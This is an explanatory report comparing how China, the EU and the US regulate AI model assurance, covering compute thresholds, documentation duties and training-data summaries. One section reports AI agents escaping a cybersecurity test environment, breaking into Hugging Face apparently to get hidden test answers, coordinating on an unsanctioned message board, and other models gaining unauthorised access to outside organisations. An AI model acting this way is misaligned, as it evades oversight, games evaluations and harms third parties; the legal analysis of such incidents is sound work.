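# Government Requirements for Assuring the Trustworthiness of AI Models in China, the European Union and the United States

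## What the rules ask of developers and where they come from

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI model, or a product built on one, meets stated requirements. Until the early 2020s, developers of general AI models mostly decided for themselves how to do this. Governments have since required parts of it by law. Chinese authorities examine public chatbots before launch. The European Union is phasing in a single statute that covers hiring tools as well as the largest models. In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most capable models, but Congress has passed no general AI statute. Many of these rules date from 2025 and 2026, and some of the most demanding duties do not apply yet.

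### A chain of four steps

An assurance scheme has four steps: a requirement, evidence that the developer meets it, a check on that evidence, and a consequence if the product or the evidence falls short. Medical devices, such as infusion pumps, went through these steps long before AI did. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. It must deliver the dose the nurse sets, within a stated margin, and sound an alarm when it cannot. The manufacturer runs the pump for many hours, records the flow, and files the results with the design and the known hazards. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration then reviews the file. In the EU, the reviewer is a "notified body", an outside testing organisation that a national authority has approved. A pump that fails stays off the market, and if a fault shows up later, the manufacturer has to recall it.

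A weak step undermines the ones after it. If the requirement is only that the pump be "safe", the manufacturer can choose an easy test. If nobody outside the company reads the file, the company can leave bad test runs out of it.

The first step in the chain, setting a requirement, is harder for a general AI model than for a pump, which has only one job. The EU's AI Act, in the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider specifies. A model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions has no single purpose to measure against, so lawmakers have had to require something else. California makes large developers set much of the requirement themselves. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*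 (2025), requires them to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Each developer chooses the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, and the state then holds it to its framework.

The timing of the check also varies. In China, the provider of a public AI service submits documents and test results to the authorities before launch, a process called filing (*bei'an*). EU law requires proof before sale for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, the European Commission relies mostly on continuing talks with developers. It calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice", and has had formal powers to fall back on since 2 August 2026. A California developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases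 a new frontier model, but needs no official approval.

### Who carries the duty, and who checks

If the pump's manufacturer adds a language model that reads the patient's notes and suggests a rate, that language model is an AI model, a trained component. The pump's software, with its screen and alarms, is an AI system. Likewise, under Recital 97 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

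Three organisations now have some responsibility for one dose. The company that trained the language model is its developer, or "provider" in EU law, and is responsible for the model. The pump manufacturer is the system's provider because it sells the system under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. A fault can start with any of them, and evidence about the model alone doesn't show whether the pump is safe.

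Jurisdictions differ in whom they regulate. California's statute defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a type of machine-based system, in wording close to the EU's definition of an AI system, but it places its duties on a narrower group, the developers of frontier models. Chinese rules on generative AI mostly apply to the service, so a company that offers a chatbot to the public is responsible for the chatbot's output, even if another company trained the underlying model.

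The rules differ widely in who carries out an assessment. In the EU, conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the law. The definition doesn't specify who must do this, and for most stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, the provider does it alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, lists the fields in which notified bodies can work, and biometric systems are the only stand-alone use on the list. The pump is different because device law already involves a notified body. In California, a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the law doesn't require it to use any. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois's new law is the first in the country to require a yearly independent audit.

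The documents also differ in how they bind developers. A statute binds everyone in its scope. A harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request, is optional, but a provider that follows one gets a legal presumption of compliance. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models works similarly, but its effect is weaker. According to Arendt's *AI Act*, a law firm's tracker, the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed in August 2025 that the code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The Commission says most of the developers with the most advanced models have signed it.

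A voluntary commitment can also become law. The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It then made the frameworks compulsory for large developers and barred them from making materially false statements about whether they follow them. Developers must also explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, even though the standards themselves are voluntary.

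### What "trustworthy" means in each place

Article 1 of the AI Act names "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as an aim, but the Act never defines "trustworthy". Its meaning has to come from the rest of the sentence, which also calls for a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. Those rights have legal weight in the Act, whose definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights as well as deaths.

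Chinese lawmakers start from security, *anquan*, a word that also covers "safety". Article 1 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, puts cyberspace sovereignty and national security ahead of the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens. Article 3 places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The 2023 measures on generative AI put these priorities into practice for AI services by requiring providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that incites subversion or endangers national security. They also call for steps against discrimination and for more accurate output, so Chinese and Western requirements overlap. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* nonetheless identifies social stability, alongside technological progress, as the core objective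 of the Chinese approach, and the content rules fit that reading.

In the US, the official list of qualities that make AI trustworthy has no legal force. It is part of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published in 2023 as voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes a trustworthy system as one that gives valid and reliable results, is safe, and withstands attack and failure. Its workings are open enough that people can explain its output and hold someone accountable for it. It also protects privacy and keeps harmful bias under control. NIST expects organisations to balance these qualities against one another, so the list sets no pass mark. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (work out the context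 and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. NIST is now revising the framework.

The binding American laws on frontier models are much narrower. California and Illinois both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the harm would come from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; from cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or from a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The federal government has concentrated on national security. In June 2026 the president ordered several agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to the White House's *Promoting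 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

These differences determine what evidence a developer collects. A hiring tool that marks down women's applications conflicts with the EU's fundamental rights and NIST's fairness criterion. It is not a catastrophic risk as California defines the term, although older discrimination law covers it. A chatbot that accurately describes the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would put its provider in breach of the rules only in China. Passing the tests in one place is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness in another.

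### The three legal orders

The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the EU as rights-oriented, China as state-led and the US as market-driven. These labels are useful, but the University of Turku comparison cites a warning that they hide disagreements within each system and the gap between legal texts and enforcement. All three sets of rules have also changed considerably since 2025.

The EU has one main statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages listed in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over those models a year later. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to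 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council blamed the late preparation of standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Without the postponement, providers would have faced a requirement without an agreed way to produce the evidence or enough people to check it. The postponement also affects which systems are covered, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

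China has no single AI law. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presents the latest amendment to the Cybersecurity Law as part of a shift from a comprehensive AI statute, whose drafting had stalled, to a more flexible framework. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but puts no duty directly on developers. Their duties come mainly from rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with other ministries, each for one kind of technology: recommendation algorithms in 2022, then "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, audio and video, including deepfakes) and generative AI services in 2023. Rules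 on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Jernite, Chen and colleagues point out in *China's AI Policies* that local regulations are invalid if they contradict national ones, so China has little of the conflict between levels of government that dominates the American debate.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the US federal government, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, gives instructions to federal agencies. Its framework is voluntary for developers, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Older statutes still apply sector by sector. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission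 can pursue companies that make deceptive claims about their products.

States have filled part of the gap. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies some of California's key definitions, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes marked differences elsewhere. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers release the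 same models everywhere.

That standard may not last. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating model development. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Until Congress or a court overrides them, the state laws are the main binding American rules written for frontier models.

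| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Regulator or responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | | |
| AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus | In force 1 August 2024; applies in stages to 2 August 2028 | Binding | AI Office (part of the Commission) for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for other systems |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | AI Office |
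| **China** | | | |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | In effect 1 March 2022 | Binding | CAC with other ministries |
| Deep synthesis provisions | In effect 10 January 2023 | Binding | CAC with other ministries |
| Interim measures for generative AI services | In effect 15 August 2023 | Binding | CAC with six other departments |
| Labelling measures for AI-generated content | In effect 1 September 2025 | Binding | CAC with three other departments |
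| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Amendments in effect 1 January 2026 | Binding; the AI article addresses the state | CAC, public security and other authorities |
| **United States** | | | |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023; revision under way | Voluntary | None; NIST maintains it |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments, among others |
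| California SB 53 | In effect 1 January 2026 | Binding | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Binding from those dates | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

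## Which developers, models and activities are covered

A company that trains a large language model may have to assess its risks under EU law, have no obligations under California's frontier law, and have to file with the Chinese authorities before launching a chatbot in China. European and American lawmakers start from the amount of computation used to train the model, while Chinese regulators consider whether the public can use the service.

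### Compute, revenue and public access

The EU AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Providers in both tiers have basic duties, such as having a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications).

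As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place a model in the lower tier if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not covered, even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it performs only a narrow task. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

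A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 threshold. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. The provider may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't avoid the upper tier by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The upper tier's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

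The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach in the EU market among the criteria. Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have high reach.

California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and add a revenue test. In California, anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer and must publish the transparency report. Only a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, also needs a frontier AI framework. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company can't avoid the test by training its models in a small subsidiary.

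The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal discussion draft from 2026. The draft would apply a revenue test to smaller developers too, counting a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. This would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a model as capable as any on the market and have lighter duties than its competitors.

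China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China (Article 2), including companies that do so through a programming interface (Article 22). They set no compute or revenue threshold. They do not cover businesses, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

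Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" have extra duties, including a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Rules from 2018 define the phrase mostly by example, listing forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreams, and other services that give people a public channel or could move them to act together. A chatbot open to everyone easily fits this description because it can give millions of people the same account of an event.

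The table shows how these tests will apply to four chatbots once the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Each chatbot is available to the public in all three places.

| Training compute and developer's revenue | European Union | California, New York, Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, any revenue | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Outside the frontier laws | Inside the generative AI measures |
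| 3.6 × 10^25 operations, any revenue | Presumed systemic risk | Outside the frontier laws | Inside |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $100 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Inside |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $1 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer, heaviest duties | Inside |

### How to count the operations

The figure of 3.6 × 10^25 comes from a formula that the Commission accepts for large "dense" language models, meaning models that use all their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on every token (a word or part of a word):

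C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of training operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to run a token through the network, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is well over the EU threshold, but its training used only about a third of the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier model in the US. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that number. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% in either direction, and an error of that size would not move this model across either threshold.

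A provider can also estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying together the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it actually uses. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 50% of it. On those assumptions, 16,000 chips would take about 53 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company has can tell whether the company's estimate is plausible.

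Many models, unlike dense ones, use a "mixture-of-experts" design that sends each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters go into the formula. If the same model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold.

The EU total includes the operations used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that isn't public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing and any experiments that only teach its engineers how to train more efficiently.

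### Why lawmakers count compute

Compute has practical advantages as a legal test because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into a single number that the developer can estimate before training begins. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models. Capability is much harder to assess in advance, since a developer can't run benchmarks on a model that doesn't exist yet, and the Commission considers it unfeasible to list every task that a general-purpose model should be able to do. Still, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, and a capable model can stay under a threshold in at least three ways.

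In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the large "parent" model. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter parent, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, writes two trillion tokens of private training text. At about two operations per parameter per token, writing the text takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and training a 40-billion-parameter model on it adds about 0.5 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, the small model's total is 2.1 × 10^24, about a fifth of the EU threshold, although it may have learned much of what the parent did. California's definition counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention distillation.

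Compute used to run a model, called inference-time compute, doesn't count toward the training total, even if a customer runs a thousand copies in parallel. A model can often solve harder problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. Writing 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 raises the compute used on a question roughly a hundredfold but leaves the training total unchanged. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way does count.

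Training is also becoming more efficient. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability each year, after two years a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations will match one that used 10^25 at the start. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would not cover the newer model. As developers' budgets grow, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

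EU law has some remedies for these problems. The legal definition behind the threshold says a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a distilled model whose benchmark scores are high enough. But it can designate only models it knows about, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold.

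The state laws rely more heavily on the compute threshold. California's statute provides for periodic review of its definitions, and New York's regulator can make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But neither state can simply designate a single unusually capable model, as the European Commission can. Compute works best as an early filter for deciding which developers must come forward, whereas the states use it to decide who is covered.

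### Open-weight, modified and foreign models

In the EU, providers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal what data it was trained on. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

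The Commission also requires an open licence, under which anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Licensors may restrict dangerous uses if the limits are proportionate. A company can also lose the exemption by making money from the model indirectly, for example by offering it only on its own website alongside advertisements.

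California's law doesn't exempt open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a frontier model available for others to modify or copy, which would include releasing the weights for public download. In China, a company that runs a public chatbot on downloaded weights must meet the legal requirements. Publishing the weights alone doesn't clearly count as offering a service to the public.

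Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the result under EU law if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to further training on five trillion tokens. A fine-tuning run on one billion tokens uses 2.4 × 10^21 operations, 5,000 times less. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant EU threshold instead.

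The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level, and describes the rule as mainly for the future. The rule keeps thousands of small companies out of the regime, but a modifier can also remove a model's trained refusals with a short fine-tuning run without becoming a provider. The Commission could still treat such a case as an exception, because the underlying legal test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. California's law has a similar gap, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

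The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If an American developer supplies a model to a Korean company, and that company sells a product containing it in the EU, the American developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the Korean company takes over the provider's duties. California's definitions do not depend on where a developer is based. China's measures cover foreign services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 20 allows the CAC to have other agencies take technical action against those that break the rules.

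### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some models never go on sale. California's law requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. China's generative AI measures do not cover internal use unless the public gets access.

EU law is harder to interpret, because most of its duties start when a provider places a model "on the market". The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens a company's European job applicants would count. It is less clear whether a model that only helps engineers write the code for its successor would count.

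*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering AI that a company uses only internally. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 adds that a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most models in internal use would already be part of a system, since a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work.

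The main objection is that, for general-purpose models, the Act's scope clause mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. Pistillo replies that, under this reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal tools but not its most capable ones.

The Act also exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It doesn't define this phrase, but it treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, based on the scale and purpose of the work. Under this test, a small model that researchers build to study deception in the laboratory would be exempt, while a model that speeds up the training of the next commercial model would not. The test has weaknesses, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the particle experiments at CERN, and a laboratory finding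 can end up in a product a year later.

Where a developer's staff work also matters, because "own use in the Union" fits a developer with engineers in Paris better than one whose staff all work in San Francisco. However, Pistillo notes that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output, and he regards the whole question as open.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the research exemption

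In July 2026, OpenAI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with software tools, escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to an early account in The Next Web, two OpenAI models, including one called Sol, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

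According to that account, the agents were trying to cheat by getting the hidden answers to their own test. METR, an independent evaluation group, reached a different conclusion in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role.

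Other companies have had similar failures. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test.

The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but lawyers dispute whether it has jurisdiction. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model from the AI Act until the model is placed on the market or put into service. In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued for a plain reading of this exemption. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development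 and testing activity" and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his reading, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The official's example was the Hugging Face incident, which affected customers in the EU.

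*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports a broader EU argument that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The rule that developers must notify the Commission before training ends fits this view, because it shows that some duties apply before release. But those duties may apply only to models that a company intends to release in the EU, which would exclude a model built purely for internal research.

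The Act might also apply through its rules on real-world testing. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did end up on real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise in which a provider takes a system outside the laboratory to gather data on its performance, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside.

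Much may therefore depend on how each model was being used before the test. On Pistillo's reading, if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model in their daily work, and that use had a sufficient link to the EU, the model had been put into service and the pre-release exemption no longer applied. The exemption would not apply to Sol either if it was already on sale in the EU, although Euronews describes the incidents as occurring before the models reached the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model that is still being tested. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

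Both readings leave a gap in the Act's coverage. Scannell's would let a developer run its most dangerous experiments outside the Act by delaying release. The official's would let the AI Office act only after an escape had affected the EU market. If the agents had broken into a company with no European customers, the AI Office would have had no basis to enforce the Act, even though the containment failure would have been just as serious.

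## Documentation of the model and its training data

When these rules apply to a model, its developer must document how it built the model and what data it used. In the EU, regulators can see most of this record, business customers some of it and the public a little. California's training-data law requires a public web page but no confidential file, while Chinese records are mainly for the authorities.

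### The EU's technical file

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Digital Omnibus left these duties unchanged, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

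The documentation for regulators is the most detailed. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists its minimum contents, including the model's architecture and size, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and filtering of the data, and the computing power, time and energy used in training. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results, and describe any red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They also write a separate safety report.

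Signatories of the Code of Practice can record most of this information on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Many of the answers are meant to be short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. Providers that don't follow the code have to show compliance in another way, which the Commission then assesses.

The form gives some readers more precise figures than others. For the 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the AI Office can get all three figures to two significant digits. A national authority, perhaps one examining a hiring tool built on the model, gets a parameter range of 100 to 500 billion, a rounded token count of 2 × 10^13, and only the order of magnitude of the compute. A company building on the model gets only the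 parameter range.

Such a company also learns the model's intended uses, the broad types of training data and how the provider cleaned them. But under the form, only regulators learn what steps the provider took to detect bias in the data. That is awkward for a company that makes a hiring tool, because it is responsible for discrimination in its own product. Article 53 entitles the company to enough information to meet its own legal duties, so it could argue for more than the form provides.

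Providers must give these companies the information without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request it, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. A provider could therefore keep complete documentation for years without any official reading it.

### The public summary of training data

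Providers give the public a summary of their training data on a six-page template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the aim is a "common minimal baseline". Providers declare whether they used public datasets, private datasets, pages they crawled from the web, their users' data, synthetic data or data from other sources. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

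For crawled data, providers list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each, though smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper may find its own site on the list, but a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites can't tell which pictures were used to train the model. The summaries also give data sizes only in broad bands, which Maynard, a blogger who compares the summaries, sorts into three ranks.

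Providers must publish the summary before they place a model on the EU market, but those whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. Early compliance was poor. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, with only a very brief description of its data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

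They did find four labelled summaries and a Microsoft file that resembled the template. They scored all five on 242 points, grouped into transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and usefulness (how easily readers can find and understand it). Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored best, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it follows the relevant privacy laws.

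Readers can learn little even when a developer scores highly. Bria, which makes image generators, scored 87% and 95%, but it trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the same research group had assessed 39 summaries but could not find another 20 that it considered mandatory, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group found some of the published summaries, including Google's and Anthropic's, only by accident, on separate pages. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the missing summaries, including those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

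Even the published summaries can give little detail. In Maynard's comparison, Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to every category of data source, and Google answered only three of the six questions.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has required a similar public summary since 1 January 2026. It covers far more developers than the state's frontier law, because it has no compute or revenue threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, which can include fine-tuning. A small company that the EU would not treat as a provider may therefore have to publish a summary in California.

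*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover under the California law. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, explain what the data is for and give the number of data points, at least as a range. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. The other topics include data cleaning, collection dates and synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and military systems.

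AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. A state Assembly committee expected the authorities to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it violates the company's right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, as reported in Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law against xAI while the case continues.

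Congress could make the case irrelevant by passing the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June 2026. The draft would override AB 2013 for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What federal agencies request

The US government also obtains documentation as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, then set out how agencies should apply the order. The memo binds agencies, but developers have to comply only if they want the contract.

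Agencies must request four things from a seller: the acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, risks and test scores; user guides; and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. Most large developers already publish much of this.

For some uses, such as public-facing chatbots, an agency may also want to request the standing instructions that steer the model's answers, the types of output its filters block, and the results of political-bias tests. One such test compares the model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. An agency can also ask which training took place abroad, and what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. Read literally, this includes changes made to comply with California's rules as well as those of China and the EU.

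The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Sellers are often resellers who know little about how the developer trained the model, so agencies may have to accept less information from them. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

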